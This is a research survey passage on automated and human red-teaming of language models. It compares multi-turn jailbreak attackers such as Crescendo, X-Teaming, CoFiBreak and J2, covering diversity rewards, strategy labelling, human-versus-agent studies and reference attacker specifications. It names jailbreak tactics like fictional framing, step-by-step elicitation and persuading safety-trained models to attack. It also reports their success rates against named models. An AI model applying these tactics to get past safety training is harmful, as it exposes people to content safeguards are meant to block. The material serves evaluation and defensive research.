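Multi-turn attackers also narrow their range of attacks during training. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained an attacker that reads the target's replies and achieved 91% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4.1. During training, the attacker tended to settle on a few framings. They tried two ways to keep its choice of tokens more random. One slightly increased the variety of attacks but was hard to tune. The other stabilised the randomness, but the attacker kept the same dominant strategy even though it could choose its words fairly freely.

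They also trained defenders against single-turn versions of these attackers. The best defender reduced the attack success rate from 23.7% to 1.7% on a general set of harmful requests, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a collection of role-play jailbreaks written by users. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that this is because the training attacks were narrow. Training an attacker against many different defenders, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, is one way to discourage such narrowing.

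### What a reward for variety costs

A more direct remedy is to reward variety itself. Song and colleagues' attacker, CoFiBreak, writes all its messages in advance, as SEMA does, and is trained with SEMA's reward for success plus two others. The coarse reward favours whichever of seven listed strategies are rare among the other attacks on the same goal. The fine reward favours wording that differs from that of other attacks, as measured by embeddings from which the goal has been removed. Only attacks that score above a threshold for effectiveness can earn either reward, since otherwise the attacker could be rewarded for novel attacks that don't work.

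Both attackers trained against Llama 3.1 8B and then sent the same kind of prewritten attack to four other models. The table compares their HarmBench results in percent.

| Target | SEMA, ASR@1 | CoFiBreak, ASR@1 | SEMA, ASR@10 | CoFiBreak, ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.6 | 68.6 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 79.8 | 69.8 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.8 | 45.3 | 87.4 | 89.9 |
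| GPT-5-mini | 5.7 | 10.7 | 23.3 | 35.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.3 | 13.2 | 24.5 | 52.8 |

Against the easier targets, CoFiBreak, the more varied attacker, scores 2 to 10 points lower than SEMA on the first attempt, but the gap disappears over ten attempts. Against the two most resistant targets, CoFiBreak does better from the start. This would make sense if the approach SEMA uses most often works on most weak models, while a stronger model may be vulnerable only to a different one. However, SEMA did better against GPT-5-mini on AdvBench, with 26.9% to CoFiBreak's 20.0% over ten attempts.

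The success rate falls as the weight of the reward increases. In a smaller test with 30 goals and five attempts each, it was 100% with a light weight, 93.3% with the weight Song and colleagues chose, and 73.3% with about twice that. Removing the effectiveness threshold raised the diversity score from 0.26 to 0.32 but lowered first-attempt success from 66.7% to 41.3%.

Other training methods differ mainly in when they reward variety. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) does so during a warm-up phase, because a strict reward for success at the start can confine the attacker to a narrow set of attacks. *MJ* (2026) offers an optional bonus for messages that differ from others at the same turn, again only for sufficiently successful attacks. *TROJail* (2025) reports that adding a diversity reward made its attacks more varied, with a comparable success rate.

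Song and colleagues found that different strategies work against different models. Successful attacks on GPT-5-mini most often hid the request in a fictional context, whereas those on Claude Opus 4.6 most often drew out instructions step by step. An attacker that relied on fiction could therefore make Claude look safer than GPT-5-mini mainly because it missed the step-by-step strategy.

### When a model assigns the strategy labels

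Strategy counts usually rely on labels from another model, and several kinds of labelling error make an attacker look more varied than it is. Suppose an attacker always uses the same strategy, and the labelling model mislabels 10% of the conversations, spreading the errors evenly over nine other labels. The measured effective number of strategies is then 1.7 instead of 1. After 1,000 conversations, all ten labels will almost certainly have appeared, so measured coverage will be 100%.

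A list that divides strategies too finely has a similar effect. If it has separate entries for theatre directors, radio producers and screenwriters, an attacker that alternates between them appears to use three strategies, although all three are the same fictional pretext. Song and colleagues evaluated CoFiBreak with a list of 397 entries and didn't merge similar ones. Some entries describe the content of a request more than the approach, such as whether the attacker asks where to obtain something or how to make it. With this list, CoFiBreak found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as SEMA in the same number of successful attacks. Overlapping entries inflate both attackers' counts, so the ratio is more trustworthy than the counts.

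Labels based on the attacker's instructions are even worse. X-Teaming's planner may write ten plans with ten personas, but the attacker model can drop the persona after the first message. Damianakis and Psounis therefore label each attack by the techniques that appear in its text. They also compare attackers at equal numbers of successes, since more successes bring more labels. In addition, they use the Vendi score, which calculates an effective number of distinct attacks from the similarities between them. The score needs no labels, so it avoids labelling errors, but it has the usual problems with wording.

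Even a correct label may name a strategy that played no part in the attack's success. CoFiBreak's coarse reward allows several strategies per turn, so the attacker can earn it by adding a neglected strategy to a message while keeping the one that already works. The labelling model has to quote a passage as evidence for each strategy, but the passage shows only that the strategy is present. A stronger check would be to remove the passage, rerun the conversation and see whether the attack still succeeds.

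People could also label a random sample and merge the categories they can't tell apart. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* reports the lack of such human labels as a limitation, and Wallace and colleagues judged GPT-Red's variety by reading its attacks, without a count that others could compare. But careful labelling can't fix an incomplete list of categories, and because researchers compile these lists from known attacks, an attacker can reach 100% coverage and still miss approaches that no one has discovered yet.

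## Human red-teamers compared with automated attackers

Developers also hire people to attack their models and find approaches missing from lists of known strategies. If skilled people often succeed where an attacker agent fails, the agent's low success rate reflects its own limits as well as the target's robustness. The best-known comparison dates from 2024, when most automated attacks still put the whole request in a single message.

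### The Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks study

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had experienced testers from the company Scale AI attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. Three of the defences (RR, LAT and CYGNET) change how the model represents harmful content internally. The fourth, DERTA, trains the model to refuse even partway through a reply. The testers used an ordinary chat window with three temperature settings and could take as many turns as they liked. Each of the 240 HarmBench goals went through a staged process:

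1. The first tester tries for up to 30 minutes and rates the result as a failure, a partial success or a full success. A failure ends work on that goal.
2. After a partial success, a second tester starts from scratch without seeing the first attempt.
3. A reviewer checks each full success. If the reviewer rejects it, a third tester starts from scratch, and a second reviewer checks any new success.
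4. GPT-4o checks every success that the reviewers approved, using HarmBench's instructions for judges.

The table gives the percentage of goals reached. The third column counts a goal if any of six automated attacks reached it.

| Defence | Human testers | Any of six automated attacks | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7 | 8.3 | 5.4 |
| LAT | 75.4 | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| DERTA | 87.9 | 68.3 | 35.0 |
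| CYGNET | 70.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence, and about 92% of them needed more than one turn. The testers succeeded 685 times on these goals. After removing sensitive and export-controlled material, Li and colleagues published 537 conversations containing 2,912 prompts. Some of the conversations come from a separate test on a model whose developers had tried to erase its knowledge of dangerous biology. The published set has gaps in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so replaying it against a new model is a poor test of robustness in those areas.

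### How fair the comparison was

CYGNET shows the largest gap between human and automated attackers, but its comparison is the weakest of the four. Li and colleagues couldn't run the automated attacks on CYGNET because it is a closed model, so they used results from its developers' paper. For the other three defences, human and automated attackers pursued the same 240 goals.

The human testers could hold a conversation, whereas all six automated attacks had to succeed with one message, so the study can't separate the advantage of being human from the advantage of having several turns. The 92% figure doesn't separate them either, because testers limited to one message would have written different messages. The multi-turn attack Crescendo would have been the natural comparison, but its code wasn't yet public.

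The budgets are also hard to compare. People had a time limit and no limit on messages, while the programs ran for their default number of steps. Some conditions favoured the programs. Two of the six could use the model's weights, and all six were tried on each goal, whereas the human attempt ended if a person failed outright. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the results one to one and note that human testing costs orders of magnitude more than automated testing.

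The human rates also depend on who the testers were. At least six people tested each defence, and one tester's habits affect the results on every goal that person attempts. Suppose six testers share the 240 goals equally and outcomes for the same tester have a correlation of 0.05. The design effect is then 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95, so the 240 goals carry about as much information as 81 independent ones. The margin of error for CYGNET's 70.4% grows from about 6 points to about 10. A 10-point margin is still far too small to explain the gaps for RR and LAT.

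A later result suggests that the automated attacks of 2024 were weak even by the standards of single-message attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, trained a model to write attack prompts by rewarding it when they succeeded. The model achieved 100% of its HarmBench goals against Circuit Breakers, the method behind RR, compared with 51.7% for human red-teamers in the earlier test. The two tests differ in other ways, but the result shows that automated attacks can break this defence too.

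### Later comparisons on the same goals

Kritz and colleagues repeated the human procedure for their study of J2, the attackers they made by persuading safety-trained models to help. Six in-house testers worked on 200 HarmBench goals, with up to 90 minutes per goal shared among three people. The researchers dropped GPT-4o's final check because they found their testers more reliable. Scale AI reports that the testers succeeded against GPT-4o on 98% of goals, compared with 93% and 91% for the first two J2 attackers. A later attacker, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 97.5%, one goal fewer than the human testers.

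GPT-4o was too easy a target to show which attacker was stronger, since both rates were so close to 100%. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a harder target, the best J2 attacker had a 60.5% success rate, lower than that of the best comparison method. The comparison methods included human testers. J2 also relied on human ideas. When an attacker's own strategies failed, the code gave it eight more written by experienced testers, and these helped most against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

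Nasr and colleagues compared people with an agent on 29 prompt-injection scenarios. More than 500 people competed for cash prizes on a public platform. The agent was a search program that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to repeatedly rewrite the most promising attacks, with up to 800 queries per scenario. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the agent succeeded in 69% of them. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the agent, and the other two did worse than the agent.

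People look better or worse than the agent depending on whether a study scores them as a crowd or individually. A crowd gets many independent tries, while the agent had one run per scenario with no restarts. Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would help the agent a lot. People look much weaker when single submissions are counted. In the competition's published results, the share of submissions that succeeded ranged from 0% to 44%. Those results used a stricter rule, which also required the target to finish its original task.

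OpenAI reports success rates of 84% for GPT-Red and 13% for human attackers. Wallace and colleagues replaced the human-written attacks from a public competition with ones written by models. OpenAI's announcement describes the two figures as shares of scenarios, but the paper calls them average success rates. If the 13% is an average over individual human attacks, a skilled person with many tries could succeed much more often.

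Access to the target explains part of GPT-Red's lead. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red-teamers when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could try drafts on the target first, as GPT-Red could. Wallace and colleagues add that their result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses. The test fixed the scenarios in advance, so people had no chance to do this, and it covered only prompt injection, in which GPT-Red specialises.

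In these comparisons, human testers and automated attackers had the same goals but not the same working time or money. A developer therefore can't use the results to judge whether spending the next $10,000 on testers or on computing would find more failures.

### What people and agents each contribute

A person who finds a weakness can use it again on the next goal. A tester who learns that the library assistant refuses to summarise a novel's last chapter but will translate it can try the translation request on the other 99 novels. Most attacker agents start each goal afresh, although PLAGUE's memory imitates this kind of learning. The drawback for measurement is that a person's results depend on the order of the goals and can't be repeated exactly, because someone who tests the same target again already knows what worked.

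People also notice harms that nobody asked them to look for. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes testers who found that GPT-4o's speech mode sometimes imitated the user's own voice. An agent working through a list of forbidden requests would probably have missed this, because its judge only checks whether the reply meets the current goal. Agents can help write new goals. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes using a model to brainstorm them, but also reports that automated testers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work.

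An agent's main advantages are volume and repetition. Human testing of 200 goals at up to 90 minutes each can take 300 hours for a single target. Harder material takes longer. In the test on erased biological knowledge, Li and colleagues' testers, who had no technical background in biosecurity, spent 240 hours recovering answers to 22 of 43 questions, or about 11 hours per answer. The six automated attacks together recovered 11 answers. An agent can run the same goals on every new version of a model, with no fatigue or memory of earlier tests.

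### A forecast for human testers

Panfilov and colleagues predict that people will become less effective as targets improve. They apply their capability-gap curve to a human tester with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898, which has a logit of 2.18. For a target with score s, the forecast is

logit(ASR) = 1.73 · (2.18 − logit(s)) − 0.79.

| Target's score | Predicted human success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.62 | 89% |
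| 0.85 | 49% |
| 0.898 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 11% |

The direction of the forecast is plausible, since a target that understands a conversation better should also be better at recognising where it is heading. The percentages depend on several assumptions, including the human score, and the forecast is very sensitive to that score. Against a target that scores 0.898, a human score of 0.80 would give a success rate of 10%, and a score of 0.95 would give 63%. The forecast also extrapolates well beyond the data, since the strongest attacker used to fit the curve scored only about 0.62.

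An exam score is probably a poor measure of how well a person can attack models. Few people could answer 90% of questions across law, physics and psychology, but someone who scores much lower may be very good at steering a conversation. The testers who recovered the erased biological knowledge had little training in biology.

The 2024 study also shows that safety training can lower human success without any increase in the target's general ability, an effect the formula leaves out. All four of the study's targets are built on Llama 3 8B, which scores no higher than 0.62, so the formula would predict human success rates of at least 89%. The testers' actual rates ranged from 52% to 88%. These results don't test the formula on ordinary models, because Panfilov and colleagues excluded Llama 3 8B as an outlier and the defences made it even more resistant.

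The forecast also assumes that testers don't learn. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people carry exploits from one goal to another, which their four automated attacks don't do. To keep the same success rate while targets improve from 0.85 to 0.95, testers would have to multiply their odds of success by about eight. That is a large increase, though smaller than the roughly fourteenfold increase a small attacker model gained from training on its own attacks. Nobody has measured how much practice improves people's odds over the same period.

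The forecast's least realistic assumption is that people work without tools. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 hacking challenges involving language models. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Only 5.2% of users automated anything, however, and they may simply have been more skilled. On some creative challenges, successful manual attacks were often about five times as fast as automated ones. A tester who can write a script or direct a strong attacker agent becomes more capable as the tools improve, so the forecast is best read as a warning about unaided testers whose methods stay the same.

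### Using human results to check an attacker agent

The most direct check is to give people a random sample of the goals on which the agent failed. Suppose an agent reaches 40 of 160 goals, a success rate of 25%. Skilled testers then try 30 of the 120 failures and reach nine. If the sample is representative, people could reach about 36 of the 120, which raises the estimated share of reachable goals to about 48%. With so small a sample, the 95% interval runs from roughly 38% to 61%, but even the lower end is well above 25%. With a limit of 90 minutes per goal, the check takes at most 45 hours, compared with 180 for all the failures.

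For this to work, the testers have to face the same version of the target, and the same final judge has to score both sides. The testers also shouldn't see the agent's transcripts beforehand, since these could lead them towards strategies it has already tried. If they reach none of the 30 goals, the result supports the agent's low success rate but doesn't prove it, because people might still be able to reach up to 9.5% of the goals the agent failed to reach, or about 11 goals. People and agents can also miss the same weaknesses, especially when the agent's strategies come from human testers, as some of J2's did.

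Human results can also be used to check whether an agent ranks targets correctly. In the 2024 study, CYGNET looked more robust than RR under automated attacks, but people succeeded more often against CYGNET. Human results can also show which kinds of goals an agent handles poorly. Li and colleagues found that automated attacks were less successful than people in some categories, such as harassment and bullying. A developer who relied on the automated results would have put too little work into those categories.

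A tester can compare an agent's conversations with successful human ones to find out why the agent fails. Li and colleagues had their human red-teamers label each success with one of seven tactics and explain their choices. If people often succeed by hiding a request among harmless symbols and the agent never tries this, its instructions are a sensible first thing to check. If the agent does try it and fails, the problem is more likely to be how it writes the messages.

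Replaying old human attacks is much cheaper than hiring testers, but it is a weaker test because the attacks can't adapt. GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack from the competition that Wallace and colleagues used; the one recorded success was a grading error. Developers may already have trained a model to resist such attacks, and a fixed attack can fail on a target that an adaptive one breaks easily. When Nasr and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini without added defences, a standard attack template never succeeded, while their search agent succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

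## Specifying a reference attacker so that studies can be compared

Two studies ran the Crescendo attacker against GPT-4o on HarmBench goals and reported very different success rates. Zhang and colleagues measured 79.3% with at most ten interactions per attempt. *Reject, Remember, Retry*, which used Crescendo as a baseline for its own attacker, R3, measured 4.4% with one attempt and 6.7% with five, even though each attempt could make up to 20 queries. The odds of success in a single attempt differ by a factor of about 80.

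### Where the gap could come from

Apart from the name and the target, the two setups had little in common.

| Part | Zhang and colleagues | Baseline for R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker model | Qwen 2.5 32B | Mistral Large, February 2024 |
| Instructions | Fixed template with examples | Short new instructions without examples |
| Judge | GPT-4o, five-point scale | CompassJudge 32B, yes or no |
| Goals | 159 | 90, with 15 from each of six categories |
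| Turns | 5 | 10 |
| Retries | Up to 3 per turn, after a reply with the lowest score | Up to 10 per attempt, after a refusal |
| Interactions | 10 | 20 |

The budget can't explain the gap, because the attacker with the larger budget had the lower success rate. The choice of goals explains little of it if the 90 goals are all among the 159. Crescendo failed on 33 of the 159, so a sample of 90 that included every failure would still contain 57 successes, or 63%. But the sample may include other HarmBench goals, and the choice of goals does affect the success rate. The same baseline succeeded in 20.0% of single attempts on the 15 goals from the original Crescendo study.

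The judge's effect is partly known. Crescendo's success rate fell from 79.3% to 67.3%, roughly halving the odds of success, when Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree. But all three judges ran on GPT-4o, so this result doesn't show how strict CompassJudge is. The baseline's judge had to consider whether a reply was correct, complete and useful, and the target's replies were limited to 512 tokens, so the judge may have rejected some harmful answers because they were cut off.

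A factor of about 44 remains after the adjustment for stricter judging. If the attacker model's capability explained all of it, the capability-gap curve would imply a difference as large as that between exam scores of 0.62 and 0.15. Mistral Large is not that weak, and the smaller Mistral model did slightly better as Crescendo's attacker, with success rates of 6.7% in one attempt and 12.2% in five. The attacker model may still have been unwilling to make the harmful request, since neither paper reports how often it did so.

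R3 used the same Mistral model, goals, target and judge model, and succeeded in 24.4% of single attempts. Changing the method alone therefore multiplied the odds of success by about seven, so the baseline's instructions are a plausible cause of much of the gap. They tell the attacker model to start harmlessly and escalate, but they omit Crescendo's distinctive feature, which is to build on the target's last reply. No published experiment has changed only these instructions, so their effect is unknown. Running them inside MT-JailBench with Qwen as the attacker model would take 159 attempts.

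The best evidence on code comes from *AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026), a framework in which a controlling model runs existing attacks. Dou and Yang compared their version of Crescendo with the one in PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming tool, on the same 200 HarmBench goals against Llama 3.1 8B. AJAR's version succeeded on 91.0% of the goals and PyRIT's on 87.5%. AJAR's version alone succeeded on 22 goals and PyRIT's alone on 15, a difference that could easily be chance. Two reasonable versions of the same attack can evidently have similar success rates.

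The difference was larger for X-Teaming, which succeeded in 65.0% of cases with its original code and 76.0% in AJAR. In 36 of the 47 cases where only AJAR succeeded, it had first deleted part of the conversation. The controlling model, DeepSeek V3.2, triggers these deletions, so the gain may come from an extra model as well as from different code.

### Seven setups called Crescendo

Other studies use the name for still other instruments. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* ran PyRIT's version 20 times per goal, with up to ten turns and ten backtracks (deletions of a refused exchange). In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) also used PyRIT, with eight turns and two backtracks, to study the shape of attack conversations. In *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against prompt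 injection with a variant from ARES, a robustness-testing tool.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) attempts to recover knowledge that developers had tried to erase from models. Its version of Crescendo takes four messages from a prepared bank, replaces at most two of them depending on the model's replies, and then asks a multiple-choice question.

| Setup | Who writes the messages | Limits | Test of success | Reported result |
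|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | GPT-4 | 10 rounds, 10 retries, 10 runs per goal | GPT-4, with a second check | 56.2% of runs and 98% of goals against GPT-4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 32B | 5 turns, 10 interactions | GPT-4o, five-point scale | 79.3% of goals against GPT-4o |
| Baseline in *Reject, Remember, Retry* | Mistral Large | 10 turns, 10 retries | CompassJudge, yes or no | 4.4% of goals against GPT-4o |
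| PyRIT, 10 turns and 10 backtracks | A language model | 20 runs per goal | A language model with written criteria | 54.2% of runs against a hardened Llama 3 8B |
| PyRIT, 8 turns and 2 backtracks | Llama 3.1 8B | 2 attacks per goal | gpt-oss-120b, score above 0.8 | 69.6% of 7,525 attacks on four models |
| ARES variant | DeepSeek V3.2 | 20 turns | gpt-oss-120b | 15% robustness for two ordinary Granite models |
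| Scripted version | A prepared bank | 5 turns | Correct multiple-choice answer | 24% to 54% correct |

The last column mixes several quantities. ARES reports robustness, which is 100% minus the success rate, so 15% means that 85% of the attacks succeeded. In the scripted version, a model that guesses at random would score 25%, so a result of 25% isn't evidence of a successful attack. The goals also differ, since Shbita and colleagues started from collections of security and prompt-injection attacks, while Ozmen and Majumdar used AdvBench, HarmBench and a third list supplied with PyRIT.

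### X-Teaming at 96% and at 44%

X-Teaming's best-known success rate is above 96%, while Qiao and colleagues measured an average of 44.0% for it over four targets. They attribute the lower figure to newer, more robust models. This explains part of the gap, since X-Teaming reached no more than about 20% against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the rate also fell on GPT-4o, which both studies tested, from 94.3% to 62.3%.

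Both studies took their goals from the same HarmBench test set and used GPT-4o to grade the replies on a five-point scale. The attacker models differed, with an altered Gemma 3 27B replacing Qwen 2.5 32B. Qiao and colleagues also ran the released code with its default configuration, which may not match the original paper's settings. Zhang and colleagues tested X-Teaming against GPT-4o and got results between the two figures, at 71.7% with ten interactions and 87.9% with up to 50.

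The 44.0% average is also uncertain because two of the runs didn't finish. It would be about 42% if X-Teaming had failed on all the missing goals and about 53% if it had succeeded on all of them.

### The fields of a specification

A reference configuration needs enough detail for other researchers to run the same attacker without contacting its developers. The table lists the fields, with an invented example for each.

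| Field | What to fix and report | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker model | Exact weights, host, safety training, complicity rate | Open 32B model, refusals removed, makes the request in 97% of attempts |
| Instructions | Full text for every model in the agent, with examples | Three files with version numbers |
| Sampling | Temperature, other random settings, token limits, seeds | Attacker 1.0, target 1.0, judges 0; replies up to 2,048 tokens |
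| Visibility | What the attacker, target and judges each see | Target loses refused exchanges; attacker keeps them |
| Budget | Turns, retries, restarts, interactions, attempts | 5 turns, 3 retries per turn, 10 interactions, 5 attempts |
| Stopping rule | What ends an attempt and what happens when retries run out | Ends at a score of 5 or at the limit; goes on to the next turn after 3 retries |
| In-loop judge | Model, instructions, input, threshold | Open 32B judge, reads the last reply |
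| Final judge | The same, with error rates for each target | Different open model, 200 human-labelled replies per target |
| Target | Dated version, test dates, system prompt, reasoning setting, tools, filters | Version of 3 March, tested 10–12 March, reasoning on, no tools |
| Goals | Exact wording, selection and order | 159 numbered goals in random order |
| Logs | All messages, scores, errors, token counts and times | One record per interaction, including deleted ones |

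Open-weight models are the best choice for the attacker and both judges, because a provider can change or withdraw a hosted model. MT-JailBench uses an open attacker model but has GPT-4o as its judge, so nobody will be able to repeat its measurements exactly once OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o. CompassJudge and gpt-oss-120b don't have this problem because their weights are open.

Ozmen and Majumdar's account of their sampling settings is unusually complete. The attacker and targets ran at a temperature of 1.0 and the judge at 0.1, and each model could write up to 1,024 tokens per turn. A specification has to give the token limits for each model and each step, because identical limits aren't always fair. *Reject, Remember, Retry* allowed R3 and GOAT 1,024 tokens per message but set no limit for ActorBreaker, because 1,024 tokens weren't enough for its plan.

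The budget needs to list retries per turn and retries per attempt separately. If an attempt allows five turns, ten interactions in total and three retries per turn, an attacker that uses all five turns has five retries to distribute, although the per-turn limit alone would allow 15. The specification also has to state whether preliminary checks on the target count toward the budget, since otherwise an attacker can gather information outside it.

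Two studies that use nearly the same five-point scale may count successes differently. Dou and Yang count scores of 4 and 5, while Qiao and colleagues count only 5. In MT-JailBench's version of the scale, a reply that scores 4 contains clearly prohibited material but doesn't fully carry out the request. Publishing the raw scores would let readers apply either threshold. Dou and Yang also keep each attack's own instructions for judging success, and they warn against using their results to rank the attacks.

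A model's name is not enough to identify the target. Cisco tested 15 commercial models with one fixed set of attacks. Multi-turn attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88.3% of the time with reasoning off and 43.5% with it on. A ranking that listed the model only by name could place it among the weakest targets or well above them.

Giving the target model tools can also raise or lower an attack's success rate. When Dou and Yang gave Llama 3.1 8B simulated tools, Crescendo's success rate fell from 91.0% to 78.0% and X-Teaming's from 76.0% to 55.5%, but ActorBreaker's rose from 51.0% to 56.0%. They suggest that tool calls interrupt the gradual build-up that Crescendo and X-Teaming depend on, but can make ActorBreaker's scenarios more concrete. A success rate measured in plain conversation therefore can't be used as the rate for an agent built on the same model.

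The studies in this comparison used lists of 90, 159 and 200 HarmBench goals, so naming the benchmark doesn't identify which goals a study used. If each study published a verdict for every numbered goal, readers could compare two attackers on the goals their lists share.

Few researchers will want to keep every field fixed, since they usually run an attacker to change something. They can still run the reference configuration once unchanged and then list the fields they altered. If the unchanged run gives 79% in one laboratory and 40% in another, researchers know that their instruments give different results before they argue about a new method.

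### What existing tools already provide

PyRIT supplies most of the working parts, including the conversation loop, the backtracking and a model that scores replies. But the two PyRIT studies in the table used different limits, goals and judging criteria, so naming the tool doesn't specify the configuration. Identifying the code also requires a version number. Sharing a tool doesn't guarantee a valid judge either. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* found that the scoring models didn't always apply the paper's definition of success, so the researchers manually carried out the five attacks that they analysed closely.

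MT-JailBench comes closer to a reference instrument. Besides its interchangeable modules, it has separate settings for turns, interactions, retries and restarts, and it lets researchers add defences to a target while keeping the attacker the same. Zhang and colleagues tried three defences against CrescendoX, their combination of Crescendo and X-Teaming, and none offered much protection. CrescendoX's success rate against GPT-4o was between 80.4% and 86.2% with a defence, compared with 84.3% in their main test without one. Against Llama 3 70B, it was between 79.1% and 84.1%, compared with 88.7%.

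Standardising the attackers also changes them. For example, Crescendo in MT-JailBench doesn't use the original tool's judges, so the results apply to the MT-JailBench version. The framework covers only text, and its published results rely on HarmBench goals and automated judges. Zhang and colleagues present it as a way to make controlled comparisons, not as an absolute measure of safety.

OpenRT, another open-source framework, also supports models that process images and includes attacks that escalate over several turns. Dou and Yang criticise both PyRIT and OpenRT for fixing most of an attack's control flow in code, whereas AJAR lets a model decide when to delete an exchange or change course. That flexibility helps find failures, but fixed code is better for a reference attacker because a controlling model adds randomness and its version and instructions must also be specified.

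### A frozen attacker and a current one

Once a configuration exists, its maintainers have to decide whether to update it. If the attacker, goals and judges are all frozen, a change in the success rate beyond chance must come from the target. But a frozen attacker succeeds less often as targets improve. In Feng and colleagues' test, Crescendo already achieves only 6 of 159 goals against GPT-6 Astra, which leaves little room to measure further improvement.

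The strongest current attacker gives a better estimate of what an adversary could achieve now. But a developer who switched from X-Teaming to the much stronger EvoFlint between two releases could see the attack success rate rise even if the newer model was more robust. EvoFlint also builds a new archive of plans for each target, so developers can fix its search procedure, starting plans and search budget, but the attacks will still differ between targets.

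Running both the frozen attacker and the current one solves part of the problem. The frozen attacker shows the trend, and the current one shows how vulnerable the target still is. Together they can also expose a target that has learned to resist only the frozen attacker, which is a real danger once that attacker's code is public. For example, training on ActorBreaker's conversations lowered ActorBreaker's success rate but barely changed X-Teaming's. A developer who saw the same pattern with the frozen and current attackers would have good reason to doubt the apparent improvement.

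### Linking old and new scales with anchor targets

Eventually the frozen attacker will stop succeeding, or one of its parts will no longer run. Anchor targets are models that testers keep unchanged and attack with both the old attacker and its replacement. The results show how much stronger the replacement is. If d is the typical difference between the two attackers' logits on the anchors, a tester can estimate the old attacker's rate on a new target from the replacement's:

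logit(old rate) ≈ logit(new rate) − d.

We can test this on Zhang and colleagues' results for 21 targets, with Crescendo as the old attacker and CrescendoX as the new one. The 12 models with downloadable weights serve as the anchors, since testers can store them. The median difference d is about 1.05, so CrescendoX has nearly three times Crescendo's odds of success. For GPT-5, CrescendoX's rate of 38.7% has a logit of −0.46. Subtracting 1.05 gives −1.51, or a predicted Crescendo rate of 18%. The table compares such predictions with the measured rates for the nine commercial models, in percent.

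| Target | CrescendoX, measured | Crescendo, predicted | Crescendo, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.3 | 65 | 78.6 |
| GPT-5 | 38.7 | 18 | 25.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.2 | 68 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.5 | 38 | 62.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.5 | 10 | 30.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2 | 7 | 21.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 81.1 | 60 | 49.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 65.4 | 40 | 28.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 52.2 | 28 | 36.5 |

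The predictions are off by 13 percentage points on average. Assuming that both attackers have the same success rate would be off by 14, so the anchors hardly help. Chance accounts for some of the error, since each measured rate has a margin of error of several points. The main problem is that CrescendoX's advantage varies from target to target and disappears on the two Claude models.

Anchors that resemble the new target might give better predictions, but the evidence is mixed. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the only anchor, the prediction for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 28%, close to the measured 30.8%. With Gemini 3 Flash as the anchor for Gemini 3 Pro, the prediction is 43%, well below the measured 62.9%. Commercial models make poor long-term anchors because their developers can withdraw them.

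Running the old and new attackers side by side on every new target is therefore safer for as long as the old one works. With 159 goals and ten interactions each, a frozen Crescendo needs at most 1,590 interactions per target. If testers must convert a rate, they should publish how much d varies between anchors and leave out any anchor with a rate near 0% or 100%. For example, CrescendoX failed on only one goal against the small model Ministral 3 8B, and a second failure would have changed that anchor's d by about 0.7.

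Anchors are more dependable as a check on the instrument. If the frozen attacker's success rate on a stored model falls from 70% to 50% between two test campaigns, the target can't be the cause. The tester should look for an altered judge, a new default setting or a bug before publishing results for any new model.
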